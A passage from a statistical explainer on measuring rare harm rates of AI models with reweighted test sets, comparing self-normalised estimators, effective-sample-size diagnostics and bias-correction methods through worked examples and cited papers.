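This holds exactly for any n. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the bias is at most the standard deviation of the estimate times the standard deviation of B. The standard deviation of B is the square root of (average weight over live traffic − 1)/n, which is 0.031 in Example A and 0.21 in Example B. Even in Example B, where the weights are very uneven and the test set is small, the bias can't exceed about a fifth of the standard deviation of the estimate. The actual ratio is about 1.5%.

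Self-normalising can reduce the total error, because the same covariance that causes the bias also dampens extreme estimates. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) illustrates this with ten people who would all give the answer 1. One has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in the sample, and the others have a 50% chance each. If four of the others appear, the plain estimate of the average answer is 0.8. If the unlikely person appears as well, it rises to about 10,000. The self-normalised estimate is 1 in both cases, because the huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

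The benefit is much smaller in Example B. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random scatter, is 1.9 percentage points for the self-normalised estimate and 2.1 for the unbiased plain one. Accepting a 10% bias reduces the typical error by about a tenth, and both estimates are still too inaccurate to be useful.

*Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Methods* also derives the test distribution that minimises the variance of a self-normalised estimate of a rare event. Half of its prompts should lead to harm. (The all-harmful test set that is ideal for the plain estimate would give a self-normalised estimate of 100%.) This half-harmful ideal is just as unattainable, but it shows the best case, for which the formulas above give a relative bias of about +2/n and a relative standard error of about 2/√n. With 200 prompts, these are 1% and 14%.

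Bias matters more when someone averages many estimates, because random errors then cancel but the bias does not. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, study this in machine learning, where an algorithm makes thousands of small updates based on slightly biased estimates. In their experiment, the effect of a constant bias persisted no matter how many updates the algorithm made.

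In Example B, a developer would need to average the harm-rate estimates from about 4,200 separate test sets before the random error fell to the size of the bias. Pooling the prompts and computing one estimate avoids this problem, because the bias then shrinks as the total number of prompts grows.

### General bounds, and why they say little about rare harms

The second-order formula is an approximation, and it requires the analyst to know how the weights of harmful cases compare with the rest. Mathematicians have also proved bounds that hold for every n and need only ρ, the average weight over live traffic. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove that for any quantity between −1 and 1,

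|bias| ≤ 12ρ/n and mean squared error ≤ 4ρ/n

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, a paper on training agents with recorded data, prove a similar pair for the same range:

|bias| ≤ √((ρ − 1)/n) and mean squared error ≤ 2(2ρ − 1)/n

They also cap the two bounds at 2 and 4, the largest possible values. Their bias bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so it is the weaker of the two in large test sets, but its smaller constant makes it tighter in small ones.

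Applied to the two examples, with all errors in percentage points, the bounds are far above the actual errors.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Actual size of the bias | 0.00004 | 0.03 |
| Bias bound, Agapiou and colleagues | 2.4 | 57 |
| Bias bound, Metelli and colleagues | 3.1 | 21 |
| Actual root-mean-square error | 0.0064 | 1.9 |
| Error bound, Agapiou and colleagues | 8.9 | 44 |
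| Error bound, Metelli and colleagues | 7.6 | 42 |

In Example A, the tighter bias bound is more than 100 times the harm rate. An analyst who ignored the test set and always reported a rate of zero would be wrong by only 0.02 percentage points, well within every bound in the table. The bound of Agapiou and colleagues would require about 780 million prompts to guarantee a root-mean-square error of half the true rate, although the actual error reaches that level with about 400 prompts.

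Subtracting ½ from every label tightens these bounds. The estimate and the true rate both fall by ½, so the error doesn't change, but the labels now lie between −½ and ½. This halves the bias bounds and divides the mean-squared-error bounds by four. The guarantee above would still take about 200 million prompts.

The proof by Metelli and colleagues shows why the bounds are so loose. They start from the difference between the self-normalised and plain estimates, much as in the covariance argument above, and then replace the estimate with its largest possible value, 1. This loosens the bound only slightly for an outcome with a rate of 50%, but makes it thousands of times too large for one with a rate of 0.02%. Using the actual standard deviation of the estimate in Example A would give a bound on the bias of 0.0002 percentage points, or 1% of the rate.

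Agapiou and colleagues note that their theorem applies directly to estimates of probabilities, including those of rare events, but is less useful for measuring the error for one specific quantity. Both points apply to rare-harm rates. The bounds cover the worst possible pattern of labels for a given set of weights, and a rare harm is usually far from that pattern. The bounds still guarantee accurate estimates of common outcomes, such as how often a model refuses a request, when the test set's ρ/n is small.

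Better general bounds are difficult to prove. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, explain that dividing by a random sum makes each term in the estimate depend on every sample, and that sharper guarantees typically require a limit on the weights or on their higher moments. Weights based on a fixed list of categories meet that requirement. A useful bound for a rare harm must also account for which prompts lead to harm, which the analyst can learn only from the harmful items in the test set. In Example B, 98% of test sets contain no harmful items, and for those the usual formula gives an estimated standard error of zero.

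## What effective sample size says about a rare rate

An estimated standard error of zero is uninformative, so analysts often judge a weighted test set by its effective sample size instead, which is the number of prompts drawn at random from live traffic that would give an estimate with the same variance. The usual formula uses only the weights, so an analyst can compute it even when no prompt led to harm. For a rare harm, though, the result is nearly a hundred times too low in Example A and about three times too high in Example B.

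### Kish's formula for fixed weights

The formula comes from Leslie Kish, a survey statistician who published it in 1965. Suppose the weights are fixed numbers and the labels are independent, all with the same variance σ². The weighted average of the labels then has variance

σ² × (w₁² + … + wₙ²) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)²

An unweighted average of m such labels has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

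Kish effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size is n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. In Example A, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,960, so the effective sample size is 510. In Example B, if the test set contains two dangerous prompts, the expected number, the weights sum to 200 and their squares sum to 1,899, so the effective sample size is 21.

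Kish intended his formula for what he called haphazard weights, which are unrelated to the outcome. The weights of a safety test set are rarely haphazard. Owen qualifies the word "fixed" in his version of the derivation because the outcome and the weight both depend on the same draw. The assumption of equal variances also fails. In Example A, ordinary prompts never lead to harm, so their labels don't vary, yet they contribute 1,960.2 of the 1,960.4 in the sum of squares. Almost all the noise that Kish's formula attributes to the estimate therefore doesn't exist.

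### Kong's approximation

In 1992 the statistician Augustine Kong derived an effective sample size for importance sampling, where the weights are random. Elvira and colleagues reconstruct the derivation, fill in the steps that Kong left out and list the assumptions. It starts from the definition:

effective sample size = n × (variance with n random live prompts) / (variance of the self-normalised estimate)

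The first approximation ignores the bias by using the variance in the denominator instead of the mean squared error, which would be more appropriate. This matters little in Examples A and B, where random error is more than 60 times the bias. The second approximation is the large-sample formula for the variance, E_q[w²(h − μ)²]/n. This equals E_p[w(h − μ)²]/n, where E_p is an average over live traffic.

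The third approximation replaces the average of the product w × (h − μ)² with the product of the two averages. The average of (h − μ)² over live traffic is μ(1 − μ), and the average of w is 1 + Var(w), where Var(w) is the variance of the weights over the test distribution. With n random live prompts the variance is μ(1 − μ)/n, so μ cancels and

effective sample size ≈ n / (1 + Var(w))

Replacing Var(w) with its sample value turns this into Kish's formula. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation of this step and found only a blog post that one of them had written.

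Most of the trouble comes from the third approximation. It drops a term that depends on whether harmful cases have unusual weights. As a fraction of the part it keeps, the dropped term is roughly

(average weight of live harmful cases − average weight over live traffic) / average weight over live traffic

In Example A this is (0.02 − 1.96)/1.96, or −99%, so keeping the dropped term would have cancelled nearly all of the variance. In Example B it is (30 − 9.49)/9.49, or +216%. According to Elvira and colleagues, Kong and two co-authors acknowledged in 1994 that nothing guaranteed the term was negligible. They liked that the result did not depend on the quantity being estimated, but that independence makes it unreliable for a rare harm.

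Elvira and colleagues also object that the formula always returns a number between 1 and n. The true value is zero when the estimate has infinite variance, and it exceeds n when the test distribution suits the question better than live traffic does. One of their examples estimates the mean of a standard normal distribution from draws centred in the wrong place. The formula is too high in this case, by a factor that grows with the shift. In large samples, it gives twice the true value for a shift of one standard deviation and five times the true value for a shift of two. When the draws have the right centre but too wide a spread, the formula can be too low. This contradicts the common belief that a low value always means the method has failed.

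The formula also doesn't account for the benefit of quotas. Elvira and colleagues built a target out of three overlapping groups and drew the same number of points from each, instead of leaving the numbers to chance. All the weights were equal, so the formula returned n, but the true effective sample size was about seven times as large. When prompts are repeated, the formula's result is too high. If a developer rewords 50 prompts 20 times each and all of them have the same weight, the formula returns 1,000.

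### An effective sample size for one harm

The third approximation is unnecessary for a harm rate, because the label takes only two values. A share μ of live cases is harmful, and for these (h − μ)² equals (1 − μ)². For the rest it equals μ². Let W₁ be the average weight of live harmful cases and W₀ the average weight of live harmless ones. Then

E_p[w(h − μ)²] = μ(1 − μ)² W₁ + (1 − μ)μ² W₀ = μ(1 − μ) × [(1 − μ)W₁ + μW₀]

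Dividing the variance with random live prompts by this one gives

harm-specific effective sample size = n / [(1 − μ)W₁ + μW₀]

When harm is rare, μW₀ is usually small and the result is close to n/W₁, so it depends almost entirely on the weights of the harmful cases.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average weight, live harmful cases | 0.02 | 30 |
| Average weight, live harmless cases | 1.96 | 9.43 |
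| Kish effective sample size | 510 | 21 |
| Harm-specific effective sample size | about 49,000 | about 7 |

These figures are easy to check against the number of harmful items. A random sample of 49,000 live prompts in Example A would contain about ten harmful cases, as a typical test set does. A sample of 510 would contain none about 90% of the time, which looks nothing like the actual test. In Example B, seven random live prompts would include a harmful one about 2% of the time, and about 2% of the test sets contain a harmful item. (The variance formula is approximate in such a small test set. The exact variance gives 8 instead of 7.)

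Kish's number isn't useless for a rare harm. Rearranging the same variance formula gives

(relative standard error)² ≈ W₁/(nμ) + 1/(Kish effective sample size)

where the Kish value is the one for the whole test distribution, n/(1 + Var(w)). The second term comes mostly from noise in the sum of the weights, so the relative standard error of a self-normalised estimate can't be much below 1 divided by the square root of the Kish value. For a value of 21 this floor is 22%. The first term is usually far larger, and in Example B it brings the relative standard error to about 700%. A low Kish value therefore does rule out a precise self-normalised estimate, but a high one doesn't guarantee it.

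Elvira and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies each weight by the quantity being estimated before applying Kish's formula. For a harm label, this applies the formula to the harmful items alone and gives an effective number of harmful items, which is 10 in a typical run of Example A. Dividing this by the estimated harm rate converts it to a number of random live prompts, 10/0.0002 = 50,000, which is close to the harm-specific value.

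### When the effective sample size is right and the estimate is still poor

Even a correct effective sample size can be misleading on its own. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the test and target distributions are the same standard normal, so every weight is 1 and both the formula and the true effective sample size equal n. The aim is to estimate how often a draw is further from zero than some threshold. As the threshold rises, the relative error grows without limit while the effective sample size stays the same. With 1,000 draws, the errors are as follows.

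| Threshold | True probability | Effective sample size | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 1,000 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1,000 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.0063% | 1,000 | 400% |
| 5 | 0.000057% | 1,000 | 4,200% |

An effective sample size of 1,000 means that the test is as good as 1,000 random live prompts, which are nearly useless for estimating the rate of a rare harm. Owen calculates that a relative error of 10% takes about 100/μ random draws, where μ is the harm rate. In Example A, that's 500,000 draws. The useful figure is the effective sample size multiplied by the harm rate, which is about 10 in Example A and 0.02 in Example B.

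Owen's example is a software project with ten tasks of random length. The project takes 15 days if everything goes to plan, and Owen estimates how often it takes more than 70 days. This happened twice in 10,000 ordinary simulations. Owen then made every task four times as long on average and weighted the results to correct for the change. The 10,000 new draws had a Kish effective sample size of about 4.9, and one draw held 43% of the total weight. That draw alone limits the effective sample size to 1/0.43², or about 5.4.

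No other common multiplier worked well either. Stretching only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, did work. With 200,000 draws, Owen estimated the probability at 0.0032% with a relative standard error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with ordinary simulation, which would have needed about 240 million draws to match this precision. Yet the Kish effective sample size was only about 7,470, and that many ordinary draws would probably not include even one overrun.

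The warning in Owen's first attempt was still useful. In that scheme the weight is largest when every task is short, so the draw with 43% of the weight was almost certainly not an overrun. In a self-normalised estimate, it would have added nothing to the numerator but made up 43% of the denominator. Owen used the plain weighted estimate, which does not divide by the sum of the weights. For the repaired version, self-normalising would have raised the relative standard error from about 1.1% to about 1.6%.

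### High values from failed samples

Owen's warning appeared because the sample happened to include the draw with the huge weight, and it would not appear in a sample that missed such draws. Example B shows this, since the Kish value there depends only on how many dangerous prompts the test set contains.

| Dangerous prompts in the test set | How often this happens | Kish effective sample size | Largest weight as a share of the total |
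|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 29 | 17.6% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 21 | 15.0% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 19 | 13.1% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 18 | 11.6% |

The test sets in the first row can't detect the harm, but their weights are all equal, so the formula returns 200, the highest possible value. An analyst who drew several test sets and kept the one with the highest effective sample size would be keeping the one least able to detect the harm.

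A different formula based on the weights won't fix this. Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016), in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures*, show that Kish's formula in effect measures how far the weights are from equal. The distance between the normalised weights and n equal weights is √(1/Kish − 1/n). They construct many alternatives from other measures of inequality, such as entropy and the Gini coefficient, and some may behave better in other uses. But they require any such measure to return n when the weights are equal, so all of them would return 200 for the failed test sets.

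Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, give a related reason to distrust the estimated variance. They prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance of the plain weighted estimate will probably be below that tolerance, however badly the two distributions match. The sample size in the proof is far too large to occur in practice (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so this objection is theoretical. But in a simulated example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws and gave a false impression of accuracy.

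They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of the weights, averaging this share over many simulated samples, and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In Example B the average is about 0.13, so the check correctly rejects the sample size. But the check requires drawing the sample repeatedly, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible with a handpicked test set. A developer with one test set sees only one row of the table, and the share in the first row is 0.005, which passes.

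Chatterjee and Diaconis also describe a case where the averaged version fails. One of a million equally likely test points makes up half of the target distribution, and the others share the rest equally. With 1,000 draws, 99.9% of samples miss that point and therefore half of the target, but the average share of the largest weight is about 0.2%, well under the threshold.

The harm-specific version uses the labels, but an analyst has to estimate it from the same test set, and it can fail in the same way. In the previous section's version of Example A, ordinary prompts also lead to harm one time in 10,000, and those cases lower the true harm-specific effective sample size from 49,000 to about 1,500. But 95% of test sets contain none of those cases, and an analyst using one of these sets would still compute about 49,000. If the test set contains one such case, the computed value drops to about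 560. The language model experiments covered later include cases where a high effective sample size was similarly misleading.

### The limit on any self-normalised estimate

A better choice of test prompts can reduce the error a great deal, but only up to a point. The variance formula can be written as the average over the test distribution of (w × |h − μ|)², divided by n. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, and the average of w × |h − μ| over the test distribution is the average of |h − μ| over live traffic. Harmful cases contribute μ × (1 − μ) to that average, and harmless cases contribute (1 − μ) × μ, so it equals 2μ(1 − μ). Dividing by μ gives the limit:

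relative standard error ≥ 2(1 − μ)/√n

To reach this limit, w × |h − μ| must be the same for every test item. This condition gives the half-harmful design from *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Methods*, in which harmful items have weight 2μ and harmless ones have weight 2(1 − μ). The even split makes sense because a self-normalised estimate compares the total weight of the harmful items with that of the harmless ones, and a test set with few items of either kind gives a poor estimate of that kind's total.

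With 1,000 prompts and the harm rate in Example A, the limit on the relative standard error is 6.3%, compared with an actual value of 32%. The ideal test set would contain about 500 harmful items instead of 10, and its harm-specific effective sample size would be about 1.25 million. But its Kish effective sample size would be 500, slightly lower than Example A's 510. An analyst choosing between the two test sets by Kish's formula would therefore pick Example A, which has about 25 times the variance.

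Under this limit, even the ideal design needs at least 400 prompts for a relative error of 10% and at least 40,000 for 1%. Like the variance formula, the limit assumes a large sample of independent draws. Fixed quotas can achieve a lower error than the limit when categories predict harm well, and so can the plain weighted estimate when the weights are exact.

### How the required sample grows with the mismatch

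All these results use the variance, which a few extreme samples can dominate. Chatterjee and Diaconis ask how many draws are needed for the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability. Their answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Here it is the average logarithm of the weight over live traffic:

D = Σ p(x) ln w(x)

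Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a sample of about exp(D) is necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates in general, provided that ln w doesn't vary too much around its average. This holds for both the plain and the self-normalised estimate.

The number of prompts required grows exponentially with D. Suppose prompts have 100 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of test prompts and 70% of live ones. Each feature adds 0.082 to D, for a total of 8.2, so the requirement is exp(8.2), or about 3,700 prompts. With 200 such features, D doubles and the requirement is squared, to about 14 million. Small differences in topic, length, language and tone can add up in this way.

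With far fewer than exp(D) draws, a self-normalised estimate can be completely wrong. Prompts with relatively low weights may make up nearly all of the test distribution but only a small share of live traffic. A small test set then probably contains only these prompts, in which case the estimate of their share of live traffic is 100%.

The theorem is a guide to orders of magnitude. Owen calculates that it guarantees a small error with 95% confidence only if n is at least about 6.5 trillion times exp(D).

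An estimate of a rare event's rate needs to be close to the true rate in relative terms. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate theorem for this case, which applies to the plain weighted estimate and replaces live traffic in the divergence with the harmful part of live traffic. The general figure, exp(D), is about 2 in both examples, so it doesn't distinguish them. The figure for harmful cases is 100 in Example A and 10,000 in Example B, which is how many test prompts it takes, on average, to find one harmful item. Example A has 1,000 prompts, ten times its figure, while Example B has 200, a fiftieth of its figure.

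Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace this approximate threshold with an exact condition. They consider a series of problems in which the event may become rarer as n grows. The ratio of the plain weighted estimate to the true rate approaches 1 if and only if w/(nμ) approaches zero in probability for a harmful case picked at random from live traffic. The expected total weight of the harmful items is nμ, so w/(nμ) is roughly how much a single case would add to the estimate, as a multiple of the true rate. For the estimate to be accurate, w/(nμ) must be small for nearly all live harmful cases. It is 0.1 in Example A and 50 in Example B.

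Beh and colleagues also prove that the expected number of harmful items must grow without limit, but that this isn't always enough. The version of Example A in which ordinary prompts occasionally lead to harm shows the problem in a single test set. Even with ten harmful items, w/(nμ) is 6.6 for the third of live harmful cases that come from ordinary prompts.

They also give a case where the variance makes the estimate look worse than it is. To estimate the probability of an extreme value of a normal distribution, they sample from the normal distribution that best matches the extreme region. The estimate converges even if n grows much more slowly than ordinary simulation would require. But its variance is infinite, so its effective sample size, defined as a ratio of variances, is zero. Reweighting a safety test set with a classifier might cause the same problem if the weights have no upper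 limit.

### What to print beside the estimate

No single diagnostic covers all of these failures, so a report should print several figures beside a reweighted harm rate: the number of harmful items, the largest weight, and both effective sample sizes. An analyst can compute the harm-specific one from the test set by putting the estimated rate r in place of μ:

r(1 − r) × (sum of weights)² / [sum of w²(h − r)²]

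Here is what these figures look like for several possible test sets. "Extended A" is the version with occasional harm from ordinary prompts.

| Test set | Harmful items | Largest weight | Kish | Harm-specific | Estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, typical | 10 | 1.98 | 510 | 49,000 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extended A, no ordinary harm found | 10 | 1.98 | 510 | 49,000 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
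| Extended A, one ordinary harm found | 11 | 1.98 | 510 | 560 | 0.22% | 0.03% |
| B, no dangerous prompts | 0 | 0.707 | 200 | undefined | 0% | 0.3% |
| B, two dangerous prompts, no harm | 0 | 30 | 21 | undefined | 0% | 0.3% |
| B, two dangerous prompts, one harmful | 1 | 30 | 21 | 8 | 15% | 0.3% |

The number of harmful items is the simplest figure to report and often the most informative. If there are none, the harm-specific effective sample size is undefined (0/0), and the report should give an upper limit on the rate instead of a standard error. Some confidence intervals use an effective sample size in place of n, so any flaw in it affects them too. If there are a few harmful items, it also helps to report the largest weight among them. In the third row, one item supplies 91% of the harmful weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one response.

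The first two rows are identical, and no statistic computed from the harmful items could distinguish them. Listing n/w for each category can help, and this can be done before anyone labels a response. If all the harm comes from one category, n/w for that category is approximately the harm-specific effective sample size. In Example A, it is 50,000 for sensitive prompts and about 505 for ordinary ones, so the test measures harm from sensitive prompts fairly well but would probably miss a rare harm from ordinary ones.

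## Corrections to the estimate, and how they did in simulations

Statisticians have proposed many corrections for weighted estimates. Some remove the bias, some limit the influence of large weights, some use a model's predictions, and some change the test set. Example B is hard for all of them, but simple enough to work out exactly.

### Removing the bias

The most direct repair estimates the leading bias term from the test set and subtracts it. With r for the self-normalised estimate, this gives

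corrected estimate = r + [sum of w²(h − r)] / (sum of weights)²

The jackknife reaches nearly the same result without a formula for the bias. The analyst leaves out each prompt in turn and recomputes the estimate. If the bias is roughly b/n with n prompts, it is b/(n − 1) with one fewer, so the following combination cancels it:

jackknife estimate = n × r − (n − 1) × (average of the n leave-one-out estimates)

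Both corrections leave a smaller bias, of order 1/n². Hartley and Ross published an exactly unbiased ratio estimator in 1954. Applied to harm rates, with f for the raw failure rate, it becomes

Hartley–Ross estimate = f + [n/(n − 1)] × (plain weighted estimate − f × average weight)

The second term is the sample covariance of weights and labels. Because exact weights average 1 over the test distribution, the live harm rate equals the test distribution's harm rate plus the covariance of weights and labels under that distribution. The method therefore needs correctly scaled weights, and with those an analyst could use the plain weighted estimate, which is already unbiased.

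Another exact method replaces one test prompt with a live prompt. *A new bias reducing modification of the finite population ratio estimator* credits Lahiri with showing in 1951 that the ordinary ratio is unbiased if the chance of drawing a sample is proportional to the sum in its denominator. Midzuno's simple way to draw such a sample is to pick the first member with probability proportional to its size and the rest as usual. Here "size" is the weight, and picking a test prompt in proportion to its weight amounts to picking a live prompt. So a test set with one random live prompt and n − 1 ordinary test prompts gives an unbiased self-normalised estimate, even when the analyst knows the weights only up to a constant.

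The table below compares these methods in Example B, where the true rate is 0.3%. The last column shows the estimate from a test set with two dangerous prompts, one of which leads to harm.

| Estimate | Average | Root-mean-square error (percentage points) | With one harmful item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | 0.270% | 1.93 | 15.0% |
| Leading bias term subtracted | 0.295% | 2.12 | 16.5% |
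| Jackknife | 0.299% | 2.15 | 16.8% |
| Hartley–Ross | 0.300% | 2.12 | 15.1% |
| One live prompt in the set | 0.300% | 2.01 | 15.0% |

All the corrections remove most or all of the bias, but they also increase the total error. The 98% of test sets that contain no harmful item still give an estimate of zero, so a correction can raise the average only by raising the estimates from the other 2%, which were already far too high.

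Removing the bias exactly can increase the standard error by much more than this. In the version of Example A where the number of sensitive prompts varies by chance, the Hartley–Ross estimate has a standard error of about 170% of the true rate, compared with 32% for the self-normalised estimate, and about 27% of test sets give a negative result. The Hartley–Ross estimate starts from the raw failure rate, which is fifty times the live rate, and relies on the covariance term to cancel almost all of it. A small excess of ordinary prompts is enough to disrupt this cancellation.

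A small test set also makes it hard to tell whether a correction has helped. Knottnerus and Scholtus (2019) warn that the widely used formulas for the variance of a ratio may seriously underestimate it in small samples, and they propose replacements.

### Reusing the same prompts: BR-SNIS

Midzuno's method needs one real draw from live traffic. BR-SNIS, which Cardoso and colleagues propose, uses the test prompts to approximate such a draw.

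1. Pick any test prompt as the "current" prompt, and divide the others into k batches of N − 1.
2. Add the current prompt to the next batch, making a pool of N, and compute the self-normalised estimate for that pool.
3. Pick a new current prompt from the pool, with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batches run out. Discard the early estimates and average the rest.
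5. Shuffle the prompts, run the whole procedure again several times, and average the results.

Each pass through step 3 makes the current prompt more like a random live one, and the bias of the later pools shrinks accordingly. Everything runs on the existing weights and labels, so the extra cost is a little computing time. For labels between −1 and 1, Cardoso and colleagues prove that the bias of the k-th pool's estimate is at most

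[4(ρ + 1 + ω) / (N − 1)] × κ^(k−1), where κ = (2ω − 1) / (2ω + N − 2)

Here ω is the largest possible weight and ρ is again the average weight over live traffic. The bound falls exponentially with the number of batches, but slowly when ω is much larger than N.

In Example B, with one starting prompt and four batches of 50, the bound on the last pool's bias is 51 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for a rate of 0.3%. The actual bias is far smaller. We can calculate it exactly because only the type of the current prompt matters in this example. The average estimate from the last pool is 0.296%, so the bias has fallen from about 10% of the true rate to 1.3%. But if the test set contains no harmful item, the estimate is still zero, however often the analyst shuffles the set.

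Cardoso and colleagues tested BR-SNIS on a seven-dimensional target with two separate peaks. With 16,384 draws, it cut the bias almost tenfold but increased the mean squared error by about 20%. Discarding fewer of the early pools cut the bias about threefold and increased the mean squared error by 10%. The gain disappeared in small samples. With 512 draws, the bias was −0.146 for ordinary self-normalising and between −0.136 and −0.154 for BR-SNIS, depending on the settings.

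The weights explain this result. In this problem ρ is about 700, so by the large-sample formula 512 draws have a Kish effective sample size below 1, and 16,384 draws have one of about 23. A sample of 512 draws probably lacks the points needed for a better estimate, and resampling cannot add them. Safety test sets with few harmful items have a similar problem.

The same experiments included an exactly unbiased method that keeps drawing samples until a random stopping rule ends the run. With a nominal budget of 512 draws, it used about 700 to 840 on average. Its estimates of a quantity that lies between −1 and 1 had a standard deviation between 1.4 and 5.2, compared with 0.24 for ordinary self-normalising. When the researchers held it strictly to the budget, its bias was about −0.2, worse than that of the method it was supposed to improve on.

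### A better denominator

Weights depend only on the prompts, so the analyst can estimate the average weight from a much larger pool than the labelled set. A developer that labelled 200 prompts chosen at random from 20,000 candidates can average the product of weight and harm label over the 200, then divide by the average weight of all 20,000. This nearly removes the bias, and it works even if the weights are known only up to a constant factor.

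Estimating the average weight from a larger pool does little to reduce the total error. Even if the average were known perfectly, the result would be the plain estimate, which is slightly less accurate than the self-normalised one in Example B. A larger pool from the same test distribution also leaves out any traffic that the distribution doesn't cover.

Known category shares are more useful. The category method described earlier, which surveys call post-stratification, multiplies each category's harm rate in the test set by its live share and adds up the results. Unlike a weight fixed in advance, this adjusts to the number of prompts from each category that the test set happens to contain. In Example B it is exactly unbiased among the 87% of test sets that contain the dangerous type. In the other 13% it is undefined, which is an advantage over the self-normalised estimate, which would be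 zero and give no warning that the category is empty. The error is about as large as before. Chance variation in the mix of prompts accounts for under 1% of the variance, and nearly all the rest comes from whether one of the two or so dangerous prompts happens to lead to harm.

**Adaptive normalisation.** Trotter and Tukey suggested in 1954 that one could divide by a blend of n and the sum of the weights:

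estimate = (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) / [(1 − λ) × n + λ × (sum of weights)]

Setting λ to 0 gives the plain estimate and setting it to 1 gives the self-normalised one, but λ doesn't have to lie between them. Khan and Ugander derive the value that minimises the large-sample variance. For a harm rate it works out as

best λ = (average weight of live harmful cases − 1) / (average weight over live traffic − 1)

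This is about −1.0 in Example A and 3.4 in Example B, so the best denominator lies outside the usual range in both. The formula depends on the harm rate itself. Khan and Ugander found in simulations that estimating λ once and plugging it in was sometimes worse than the plain estimate. Updating λ and the estimate in turn leads to a simple formula:

adaptive estimate = plain weighted estimate + β × (1 − average weight)

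where β is the covariance of w × h and w, divided by the variance of w. In large samples its variance is never above that of either standard estimate.

Khan and Ugander tested this by repeatedly sampling from 2,896 Swiss municipalities, with larger municipalities more likely to be chosen. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimates of average wooded area and average industrial area.

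| Quantity and expected sample | Plain | Self-normalised | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooded area, 50 | 68.4 | 95.3 | 61.5 |
| Wooded area, 250 | 27.8 | 39.3 | 23.1 |
| Industrial area, 50 | 2.51 | 2.52 | 2.45 |
| Industrial area, 250 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The gain over the better standard estimate is 10% to 17% for wooded area, which is closely related to the sampling probabilities, and 2% to 5% for industrial area, which is not closely related to them. A rare harm is more like industrial area, because the weights can explain only about 1% of the variance of the plain estimate in either of our examples. The best λ lowers the standard error of the self-normalised estimate by about 2% in Example A and 0.2% in Example B.

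Small samples can reverse the gain. Khan and Ugander warn that their method may reduce the variance without reducing the total error when there are few observations and poor overlap. In Example B, if a test set contains one dangerous prompt and that prompt leads to harm, the adaptive formula with ordinary sample covariances gives an estimate of 30%, compared with 17.6% from self-normalising.

### Limiting the large weights

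Capping the weights reduces the variance but lowers the estimate in Example B. Here are both effects for different caps on the dangerous type's weight, which is 30 uncapped.

| Cap | Rate that the estimate converges to | Root-mean-square error with 200 prompts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300% | 1.93 |
| 20 | 0.222% | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.125% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.067% | 0.52 |

The lowest cap has the smallest error in the last column, but always reporting zero, whatever the test results, would give an even smaller error of 0.30 points. When harm is rare and the test set is small, choosing a cap to minimise this error pushes the estimate towards zero. A developer trying to find out whether a model is safe should not choose the cap this way.

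A fixed cap also limits how much additional data can reduce the error. In Example B, the cap of 10 lowers the error up to about 24,000 prompts and raises it after that. London, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, found the same pattern in simulated recommendation data, where they reweighted the results of one ranking system to predict those of another. They compared caps of 10, 20 and 50 with self-normalising, on samples of 1,000 to a million records. More data reduced the error of the self-normalised estimates but not that of the capped ones, and from 10,000 records upwards a self-normalised estimate was the most accurate of the realistic methods.

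In 2008, Ionides proposed a cap that grows in proportion to √n, so that the bias eventually disappears. For weights that average 1, the cap in Example B would be about 14 with 200 prompts, which still removes more than half of the dangerous type's weight. The cap would stop affecting the estimate with 900 prompts.

Pareto smoothing, which Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues developed, replaces the cap with a fitted curve. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (the top fifth, or the top 3√n if that is fewer). It then replaces each of these weights with the value that the fitted distribution predicts for its rank. The fit also yields a shape parameter k. A k above 0.5 implies that the weights have infinite variance, and by a common rule, estimates are unreliable when k exceeds about 0.7.

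Smoothing the largest weights suits the continuous weights that a classifier produces, but not a short list of category weights. In Example B, the method would take the 40 largest weights. In a typical test set, these are two weights of 30 and 38 weights of 0.707, and no smooth curve describes them. If the test set contains no items of the dangerous type, all 200 weights are equal and there is no tail to diagnose. Even with continuous weights, smoothing uses only their ranks, so it can shrink the weight of the one harmful item in the set, just as a cap would.

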